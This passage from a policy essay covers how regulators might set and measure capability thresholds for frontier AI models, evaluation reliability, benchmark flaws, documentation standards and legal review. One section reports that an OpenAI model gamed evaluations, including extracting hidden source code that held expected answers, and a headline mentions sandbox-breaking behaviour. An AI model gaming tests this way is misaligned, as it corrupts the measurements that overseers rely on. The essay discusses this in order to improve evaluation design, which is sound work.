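The rule sets the bar as a probability, which officials have to turn into a result that a model can reach or fail to reach. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold might limit how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. This is closer to what people care about than whether a model can complete an attack, but much harder to measure. Koessler et al. recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) also favours relying mainly on capability thresholds.

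The FRONTIER Act's risk threshold specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely. It describes the required risk only as "foreseeable and material", which one official could read as a 1% chance and another as 30%.

A fixed capability threshold stays the same until someone formally changes it. OpenAI's definition of Critical is an example, as are the compute limits in some laws. Developers know what the threshold is and can plan for it, and officials can't quietly relax it for a favoured company. But a fixed threshold doesn't account for what other models can do.

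*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines capability thresholds as levels at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm "relative to existing tools". A relative threshold like this fits the basic rule well because M includes only preventable harm, and it particularly suits export controls.

The drawback of comparing new models with existing ones is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose a regulator lets through any model that adds no more than 5% to the harm possible with existing ones. If each new model added the full 5%, every one would pass, yet the possible harm would more than double after 15 releases. The regulator could instead fix the baseline at a particular date or leave other AI models out of it. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly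 takes the second approach. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form elsewhere, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A model's answer could therefore be excluded because a textbook contains similar information, but not because another chatbot provides it. The definition also refers to weapons assistance that is "not publicly available", and the bill doesn't make clear whether help from a free open model would count as available.

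Leaving other models out of the comparison keeps the baseline from gradually rising, but it could lead officials to restrict a model when doing so achieves nothing. That risk may be acceptable in licensing, where a regulator may be able to restrict all the similar models together. An export authority can't control foreign models, so it should keep them in the comparison.

Officials can also ask experts to set the threshold. Examination boards have formal methods for this, and one of the best known comes from the American psychometrician William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Applied to a biology suite, it would work roughly like this:

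1. The panel agrees on a description of a borderline model, which is just capable enough to give a novice substantial help with a known biological weapon.
2. Each expert estimates the probability that the borderline model would complete each task in the suite.
3. Each expert's probabilities add up to a proposed threshold, and the average across the panel becomes the threshold for the suite.

If a panel's average estimates for five tasks were 90%, 70%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the threshold would be 2.8 tasks out of five, or 56%. Many panels discuss their estimates, look at real results and then estimate again.

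This is more transparent than an unexplained judgement, because anyone can see where the experts disagreed. But it would be harder to use for AI models than for nursing exams. Experienced nurses have worked with many colleagues who were barely competent, but nobody has knowingly examined a model that was barely dangerous. Models are also uneven, and may complete a task the panel thought hard while failing one it thought easy. The experts' estimates may also be badly off, as the specialists' forecasts were for the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

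In another method, contrasting groups, examiners compare the scores of people known to be competent with those of people known not to be, and set the cut score where it best separates the two groups. This avoids the need for estimates about an imaginary candidate. For AI, the method would require a group of models already known to be dangerous from better evidence than the suite itself, such as uplift trials. There are currently too few such trials to do this.

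Angoff's method estimates where a dangerous capability begins. It doesn't address how many false alarms society should accept to avoid a miss, and biologists have no special authority on that question. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to define acceptable risk. It would be sensible for an expert panel to set the capability level and for officials who move the threshold above or below it to publish how bad they assumed a false alarm and a miss to be.

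### When every new model passes

If capabilities keep rising, every new frontier model will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, and the test will no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. Suppose every model in the worked example scores above the threshold. A positive result then leaves the chance of danger at 5%, the same as before the test, so officials can only restrict every model or none.

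Something like this has started in cybersecurity. A perfect score on ExploitBench cannot distinguish Astra from a stronger successor, which is another reason to build harder tests. OpenAI gave its second Critical rating, the highest in its framework, to GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, about two months after the first.

Officials should first find out why so many models exceed the threshold. The test may have become too easy, perhaps because developers train on similar tasks, in which case officials need a harder test of the same danger. If instead most new models really have become dangerous, raising the threshold would just relabel them as acceptable because they are common. Restricting one model does achieve less when many others can do the same damage, but restricting all of them might still achieve a great deal.

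### Graded responses

Much of the difficulty in setting a threshold comes from having to choose between full release and a ban. A graded system instead has several thresholds, each with a different response.

Suppose banning a safe model and failing to ban a dangerous one would each do 100 units of harm. A ban is then justified only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 50%. Officials could instead require identity checks for advanced cyber work. These would do 4 units of harm if the model were safe and prevent 60 if it were dangerous, so they are justified above 4/(4 + 60), or about 6%. A flagged model with a 32% chance of being dangerous should therefore face identity checks but not a ban.

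Having checks as an option also raises the threshold for a ban, because a ban must then be better than the checks, not just better than doing nothing. In this example, a ban is the best choice only when the chance of danger exceeds about 71%. If a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm and the checks still prevented 60% of the harm, the threshold for a ban would rise from 5% to about 11%, and the flagged model's chance of danger would still be above it.

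AI companies already work this way. As with version 5, Anthropic gives the public Fable 5.2 and reserves the less restricted Mythos 5.2 mainly for organisations that pass its verification programmes. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that when Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI likewise gave GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted security customers at first. OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, so a complete ban could deprive defenders of a valuable tool for finding such flaws.

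Governments could do something similar. The FRONTIER Act would let an emergency order cover only certain users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while specified safeguards are missing. An order against a model like Fable 5 could then have ended automatically once testers confirmed that a new classifier worked.

Graded responses still produce false alarms, though smaller ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August because so many were false positives, but kept blocking areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic later recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and says the safeguards are equally robust. If that is right,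 the company has reduced F without raising misses, which is better than moving a threshold in either direction.

Identity checks also favour large, established organisations over independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove that their work is legitimate. Graded access depends on the developer controlling who uses the model, so the choice between release and a ban is much harder to avoid for an open model. A regulator can still ask the developer to offer the model as a hosted service first, and use that period to see what people manage to do with it.

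## How repeatable a result must be

Wherever officials set a threshold, some models will score close to it, and a second honest evaluation might put them on the other side. Reliability, the degree to which repeating an evaluation gives the same result, matters most for these models. By contrast, a model that succeeds 95% of the time will exceed a 50% limit in almost any competent test.

Results can vary for at least seven reasons:

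| Source of variation | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Chance between runs | Give the same model the same task many times with the same settings |
| Choice of tasks | Estimate how much the average would change with a different sample of tasks |
| Graders | Have several people or programs mark the same work, and check automated marks against expert ones |
| Elicitation | Give separate teams the same model and the same budget |
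| Test software | Keep the model and tasks fixed, and change the agent program, its memory or the token budget |
| Model updates | Rerun a fixed set of tasks on each version |
| Laboratories | Have several laboratories run the whole suite on one model without seeing each other's results |

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off the randomness in how it picks words, but doesn't make its results fully repeatable. Outputs still vary between runs, for example because of how a provider batches requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network has ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU.

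*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across 60,000 attempts at problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. People comparing AI systems often report improvements of only 2 or 3 points, which could come from this variation alone.

### The British network-attack range

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, became the first to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. A later checkpoint (a saved version of the same model) finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

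If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the earlier version's 30% success rate has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and the later version's 60% has one of about 26% to 88%. If a rule restricted models that finish the attack more than half the time, neither result would be enough to tell whether the model was over the limit.

The two counts aren't enough to show that the later version was better at this attack. If both versions had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts each would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. AISI does have other evidence of improvement. The later version finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version had never finished it.

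The approximate margin of error for a success rate p measured over n runs is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes 96 runs. Halving the margin to 5 points takes about 384. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so 100 runs could use 10 billion tokens on one model and one range.

A short run of failures is also weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26% (the one-sided 95% upper bound), because a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. Evaluators need 59 failures in a row to lower the bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

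Counting completed steps gives more information from each expensive run, because it distinguishes a model that nearly finished from one that got stuck at the start. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. A rule about completed attacks still has to be based on how many runs complete the whole attack.

Officials also need to decide which success rate they care about. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, but an agency usually needs a product to work every time. A product that completes a job 90% of the time completes five in a row only 59% of the time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that benchmark guidance should treat this kind of consistency as a separate goal alongside accuracy.

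### More runs or more tasks

Most suites contain many tasks, and officials want to know how a model would do on similar tasks that the suite leaves out. Running the same tasks again only partly answers that. If a suite has M tasks and evaluators run each one n times, the standard error of the average score is roughly

√(σ<sub>b</sub>² / M + σ<sub>w</sub>² / (Mn)),

where σ<sub>b</sub> is the variation between tasks and σ<sub>w</sub> the variation between runs of the same task. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point with up to 40 runs per task. Extra runs shrink the chance noise, with diminishing returns, but the variation between tasks remains.

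Suppose a model succeeds 50% of the time on average, and its success rates on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Running six tasks once each gives a standard error of about 20 points. Running each task ten times reduces it to about 13, and more runs of the same tasks cannot bring it below about 12. Using the 60 runs on 60 different tasks instead would reduce it to about 6.

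AISI's estimates are uncertain for longer cyber tasks because only six tasks in its main suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and it has few human timings for those six. To show this uncertainty, AISI repeatedly recalculates its estimates from random samples of both tasks and runs. The newest models it has tested succeed so often on the long tasks that the suite can barely measure their ability.

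*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) proposes using generalized linear mixed models to separate these kinds of variation. Like the method behind CAISI's combined scores, these statistical models estimate ability and difficulty together. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the work, describes a trial on 22 language models and three benchmarks. A group of the language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on problems about logical validity. Compared with the logic problems, their results on the table problems varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to the next. An evaluator would therefore gain more from adding table questions and from repeating the logic problems.

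The same work shows that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which covers similar questions outside the benchmark. An agency that wants to predict performance on its own work should usually use generalized accuracy, even though its intervals are wider.

Statistical modelling can also reduce the number of runs needed. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fitted a model to five trials per task, and its results closely matched a reference based on 80. This reduction depends on assumptions about how success rates vary between tasks, which evaluators should check before using the method near a legal threshold. Such models cannot provide information about types of task that the suite lacks.

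### Cheating and disagreement between graders

A decision about marking can change a result more than chance does. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested using the same type of agent program. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

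| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, and discarding it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

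METR still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That seems reasonable for a safety assessment, but a licensing authority would have to ask how much of the evidence came from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

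METR believes the prompts and the wording of the task instructions also affect how often a model cheats, so another laboratory might have found a different rate. Evaluators can limit the problem by removing loopholes and deciding before the test how they will score cheating.

When work takes expert judgement to grade, graders can disagree about honest attempts too. Percentage agreement is a poor measure of this because graders often agree by chance. Two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree on 82% of them. If two real graders with the same pass rate agree on 90% of answers, they achieve only about 44% of the possible improvement over chance, (90 − 82) / (100 − 82).

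Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. He proposes a minimum score on such a measure of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 where the results determine deployment or legal compliance. These levels are his own, but it makes sense to require more agreement for more consequential decisions. Graders can also agree because they make the same mistake, which is why the International Network wants evaluators to compare automated grades with human grades on a representative sample.

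### Test software, elicitation and updates

Some of the clearest evidence of measurement problems comes from general benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games and two sets of coding tasks. None of them tests a dangerous capability, but evaluations that do could have the same problems.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard test software, in which a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The higher score comes from software that uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. With these features, Astra scored 96.7% even at its lowest reasoning setting, well above its score at the highest setting in the standard software.

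OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retains the model's reasoning and one that condenses long conversations.

Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they measure different things. ARC Prize uses the standard software to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the other software to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Comparing scores across the two is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9%, from the other software, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard software. TNW had itself published the comparison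 without mentioning that the software differed.

Limits on computing have a similar effect in AISI's cyber tests. To compare models over time, AISI caps its main suite at 2.5 million tokens per task, which it says understates what the newest models can do. GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks with the cap, and on every attempt at the sixth when the cap was removed. A regulator worried about well-funded attackers should prefer the result without the cap.

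Elicitation can also inflate a result. If evaluators try dozens of prompts and report the best one's score on the tasks they used to choose it, part of its lead over the other prompts will be luck. The International Network recommends looking at a handful of tasks first, using roughly 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune the prompts and settings, and keeping the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. This is sound advice, but a suite of 40 difficult attack tasks would leave only 8 to 12 for scoring, so small suites can't easily provide both strong elicitation and a precise estimate.

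A model's name doesn't fully identify the tested system. Two versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, and hosting companies may run the same model with different memory limits or less precise weights to save money. The International Network suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large discrepancy. This check can reveal faulty hosting, but it may miss a mistake that both the evaluator and the developer made.

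Two laboratories can differ in all these ways at once. To measure the combined effect, several laboratories could test one fixed version of a model using only the suite's written procedure. If their scores differed by more than the random variation between runs, the procedure would leave too many choices open for a regulator to treat the laboratories as interchangeable.

### Faulty tests

Repeating a test does not correct mistakes in its questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. An earlier OpenAI model had failed to solve each of the 138 consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82. In one case, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution using any other name would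 fail.

Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could also reproduce some of the problems or solutions from memory. Faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. CAISI still included the benchmark in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro two months later. GPT-5.5's seven-point lead over V4 Pro on it therefore deserves little weight.

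OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, while experienced software engineers identified 249. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes.

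Running a broken task a hundred times only gives a more precise measurement of the wrong thing. Before anyone bases an important decision on a suite, people who did not write it should check the tasks that models always fail and a sample of those they pass.

### Opposite verdicts near a threshold

Suppose a rule restricts any model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts at a simulated attack. Two laboratories test the same model with the same software and make no mistakes. If each laboratory's result has probability q of leading to a restriction, the probability that the two reach opposite verdicts is 2q(1 − q).

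| True success rate | Opposite verdicts with 10 runs each | Opposite verdicts with 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 46% | 5% |
| 50% | 47% | 50% |
| 60% | 28% | 3% |
| 70% | 9% | Under 0.1% |

When laboratories do ten runs, they often reach contradictory verdicts, even on a model well below the limit. With 100 runs, contradictory verdicts mostly disappear for models at least 10 points from the limit. A model exactly at the limit remains about as likely to pass as to fail, however many runs the laboratories do.

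The rule can deal with this by allowing a third verdict, "unresolved". A laboratory would report that a model is above the limit only if the whole 95% interval lies above it, and below the limit only if the whole interval lies below it. With ten runs and a 50% limit, a verdict of "above" would require at least nine successes, and a verdict of "below" at most one. Both Mythos Preview results would be unresolved. With the third verdict, two laboratories would almost never contradict each other by chance alone, but many ten-run tests would be unresolved.

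Differences in software can still produce contradictory results, however many times the test is run. If the limit on ARC-AGI-3 were 80%, Astra would fall below it in one set-up and exceed it in the other. A rule with a numerical limit therefore also has to specify the test software and budget.

### Precision for each decision

An early warning needs the least precision. After one verified success, the developer can add safeguards without knowing whether the true rate is 10% or 60%. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a 95% chance in 29 runs. Ten runs are therefore a reasonable first look, as long as the developer doesn't clear the model just because all ten fail.

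A licence decision needs a result whose uncertainty interval lies clearly on one side of the limit. An authority could start with ten runs and continue to about 100 if the result is unresolved. It should fix the stopping rule in advance, because otherwise a tester could stop whenever the results happened to favour one side. The authority should also have a second laboratory repeat any result that would keep a model off the market. If the result is still unresolved, the authority has to decide by weighing the consequences of a false alarm against those of a miss.

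NIST's draft guide AI 800-2 offers limited help here because NIST wrote it for automated benchmarks and plans separate guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. The International Network's document also leaves out agent tests, safeguard tests, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, which would supply much of the evidence for a licence.

For an export order, officials have to compare the American model with the best alternative available to foreign users, and a difference between two models is harder to measure than either model's score. Near a 50% success rate, measuring the difference with a margin of error of 10 points takes about 190 runs of each model. Equal scores in a small test do not show that two models are equally capable. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos Preview both finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, but a true difference of 35 points in either direction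 would fit those results.

Officials may not always need to know the exact difference in capability between domestic and foreign models. A single completed attack by a foreign model under proper test conditions is good evidence of foreign availability. Showing that no foreign model can complete the attack takes much more evidence, including a long run of failures with strong elicitation.

Ranking bidders takes more precision when their scores are close. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 percentage points takes nine full benchmark runs per product, and a 95% chance takes 15. This assumes that a product's score typically varies by 1.5 points between runs. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about four times as many runs.

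All bidders should face the same tasks, and the agency should average all of each bidder's runs. Under the same assumption, a vendor that ran the benchmark five times and submitted only its best score would gain about 1.7 points on average, enough to overtake a slightly better rival. If the difference between bidders' averages is within the margin of error, the agency should treat the bids as tied on performance and choose on price or another criterion it announced beforehand.

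## What must be recorded, disclosed and open to challenge

A second laboratory can repeat an evaluation only if the first wrote down what it did. When a developer tests its own model, informal notes may be enough, because the testers can explain anything unclear to the managers who make the decision. But a company that loses a contract or its foreign customers because of a test needs the details in writing, and so does any judge who hears its complaint.

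### The evaluation record

The most detailed public proposal for such a record is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six groups and was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The table lists what a record needs if a government is going to act on it, and whether STREAM's checklist includes each item.

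| Part of the record | What the evaluators should write down | On STREAM's checklist? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version and settings | Yes, for the version |
| Safeguards | Which were on, off or weakened | Yes |
| Tools and budget | Agent program, prompts, tokens and number of attempts | Yes, as part of elicitation |
| Tasks | Number, format, origin and an example | Mostly |
| Raw logs | Everything the model did in each run, including discarded runs | No |
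| Grading | Who or what marked the work, how, and how often graders agreed | Yes |
| Uncertainty | Number of runs and the margin of error | Yes |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who supplied access and who could change the text | No |
| Unsupported uses | Decisions for which the evidence is too weak | No |

Small omissions can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which built the test, asked for every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling. An official who saw only the 59% scores would have missed the improvement.

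A reviewer also has to know how many attempts at each task a reported score allows. Some developers report "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves a task 20% of the time on one attempt has a pass@5 of about 67%, if the attempts are independent. Either figure could be the right one to use, depending on the decision.

STREAM's checklist leaves out three items that matter much more when someone outside the company relies on the result. One is the raw logs, which let a reviewer check whether the model completed an attack or found a leaked answer. Because logs can contain working attack instructions, the evaluators may have to store them securely and let reviewers read them on site.

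A reviewer should know about any conflict of interest, even though a conflict doesn't make a result wrong. For example, any official using METR's findings on GPT-5.6 Sol would want the file to include the fact that METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish them.

The statement of unsupported uses could be short. For the simulated attack without safeguards, it might read: "We did not test the released product or any foreign model. This result does not show what a member of the public could do, or whether an export control would work." An institution that had to make a validity case for a new use would then find it harder to claim it had misunderstood the test.

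### What developers report and what guidance asks for

Reed and colleagues checked three model reports (also called system cards) from spring 2025 against STREAM's criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion at least partly, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. Individual tests were documented considerably less well. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23 applicable criteria, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

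No report gave full details of elicitation, included an example benchmark question, or specified what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong. The last omission would be serious in a licensing case, because the conclusion is hardly based on the test if no result could have changed it.

The Gemini report also compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro came out ahead on three tests and roughly level on the other three. (For the virology test, the experts had taken the harder version.)

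All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show what developers reported unprompted. Newer system cards may be better. But these companies were already among the most open, and some of their competitors published too little to assess. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every criterion by thoroughly describing a bad test.

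Developers can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a developer that signs the code must submit a safety and security model report before release and update it as the risks change. The report documents how the developer identified, analysed and reduced risks, and covers external evaluations.

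The code also requires state-of-the-art elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers (quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). The developer's report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which is far short of full logs but enough to reveal some crude scoring mistakes. The report goes to the Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, so a foreign regulator or government buyer would have to ask the developer for the rest.

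American guidance is less demanding. NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, covers setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but hopes it will also inform purchasing. A companion document on statistical models, AI 800-3, lists procurers among its intended readers. Both are voluntary, so an agency that wants a complete record has to ask for one in its contract.

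### Challenging a decision in US law

How good the record has to be depends partly on who can challenge the decision.

| Decision | Where a company can challenge it | What the reviewer mainly examines |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of a release licence, if Congress creates one | Federal court | Whether the agency's reasons follow from its record |
| Contract award | Government Accountability Office (GAO) or Court of Federal Claims | Whether the agency followed the law and its announced criteria |
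| Exclusion from federal supply chains | Federal appeals court in Washington | The agency's record, which may include classified evidence |
| Export control | The Commerce Department itself, or a court on narrow grounds | Whether Commerce had the power to act |

The Administrative Procedure Act would set the default rules for a licence. A court can set aside an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. The judge normally looks only at the evidence the agency had when it decided, and the agency can't defend itself with reasons it thought of later. Courts give agencies considerable leeway on technical questions, and the Supreme Court told judges in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC*, a 1983 case about nuclear waste, to be especially deferential when an agency makes scientific predictions within its expertise. A regulator could therefore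 successfully defend a decision based on imperfect tests if it explained their limits and why it acted anyway.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that a licensing system for AI models could survive most constitutional challenges, but that Congress would first have to authorise it by law. Mark and Scher worry less about those challenges than about ordinary agency procedure being too slow for AI. They consider the due process risk negligible, but advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. This is good advice, because a company with no recognised entitlement may have no right to a hearing.

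The present American system gives developers much less opportunity to challenge decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act generally allows courts to review only final agency action, meaning a completed decision with legal consequences. A request that a company agrees to, like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6, is hard to fit into that definition. If the Center for American Progress is right that the administration runs a de facto licensing system, developers face the restrictions of a licence without the usual right to appeal.

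Procurement has the best-established route for challenging a decision. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), usually within ten days of learning the grounds, and GAO decides within 100 days. If the protest arrives soon enough after the award, the agency must normally suspend the contract until GAO decides. GAO can only recommend a remedy, but agencies nearly always comply. The bidder can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, which can issue binding orders. In either case, the bidder has to show that it could have won the contract without the agency's mistake.

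A company that objects to a benchmark named in the solicitation has to protest before bids are due, rather than waiting to find out whether it does well on the benchmark.

Exclusion orders like the one against DeepSeek follow a separate procedure under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The company has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington for review, and the government can show the judges classified evidence that the company never sees.

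Export control gives companies the least protection. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts Commerce's functions under the Act from the ordinary rules on judicial review. The Act requires notice and the opportunity for a hearing before Commerce imposes a civil penalty, but this doesn't cover new licence requirements, which are not penalties. A company can generally appeal an administrative action within 45 days to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the bureau that issues most of these decisions.

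Courts can still hear claims that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, though the second kind rarely succeeds. In 2022 the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile maker, because the company hadn't shown that Commerce had violated a clear command in the statute. A developer challenging an order as poorly explained as the Fable 5 directive would have to meet a similar test, and showing that the technical evidence was weak might not help it much.

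Suppose a thorough report shows that a model without safeguards completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 runs, and that nobody tested the released product or foreign models. An agency that refused a licence on this evidence alone could lose in court, because the evidence doesn't cover the product it refused to license. A purchasing decision based on the same report would probably survive a protest if the solicitation had announced the test and every bidder had taken it under the same conditions, but would probably fail if the agency had introduced the test after the bids arrived. An export order based on the report might well stand, since a court would be unlikely to examine the science.

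Success in court is therefore a very weak sign that the evidence for an export control is good. To compensate, Commerce could have specialists from another department check the record before it sends an order.

### What the White House withheld

Nobody can judge whether officials applied a standard properly without seeing it. The White House finished its framework for reviewing frontier models in early August 2026 but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. A spokesperson defended keeping it private, telling reporters that the administration was not obliged to "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

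The secrecy affects some companies more than others. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that three developers had commented on a draft, while much of the industry still didn't know which models the framework covered or who the trusted partners were. Customers also lack information. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say that one took place. Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, but a buyer comparing Astra with a rival may not be able to find out whether the rival went through the same process.

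On August 7 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) also asked the government to list anything it withheld and explain why. On September 1 the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology policy, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

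The first release came within two weeks and ran to 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the pages were almost entirely redacted. They showed little more than that Michael Kratsios, the director of the science office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the system, and the terms for joining a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

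Its letter of October 30 withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the accompanying index:

| Withheld records | Pages | Grounds claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity information-sharing law, privileged deliberations or advice |
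| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 | Privileged deliberations or advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The case for withholding the partners' names is reasonable. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, and hackers would also learn from a published list which companies to attack to reach an unreleased model.

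The case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, and the framework was reportedly unclassified in August. Officials may have classified it later, which the rules allow under certain conditions, or the exemption may apply only to some passages. But Axios reported that the framework was supposed to set out terms on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk, and it is hard to see how every word of those terms could damage national security if published. The letter nevertheless says that no part of any record can be released separately.

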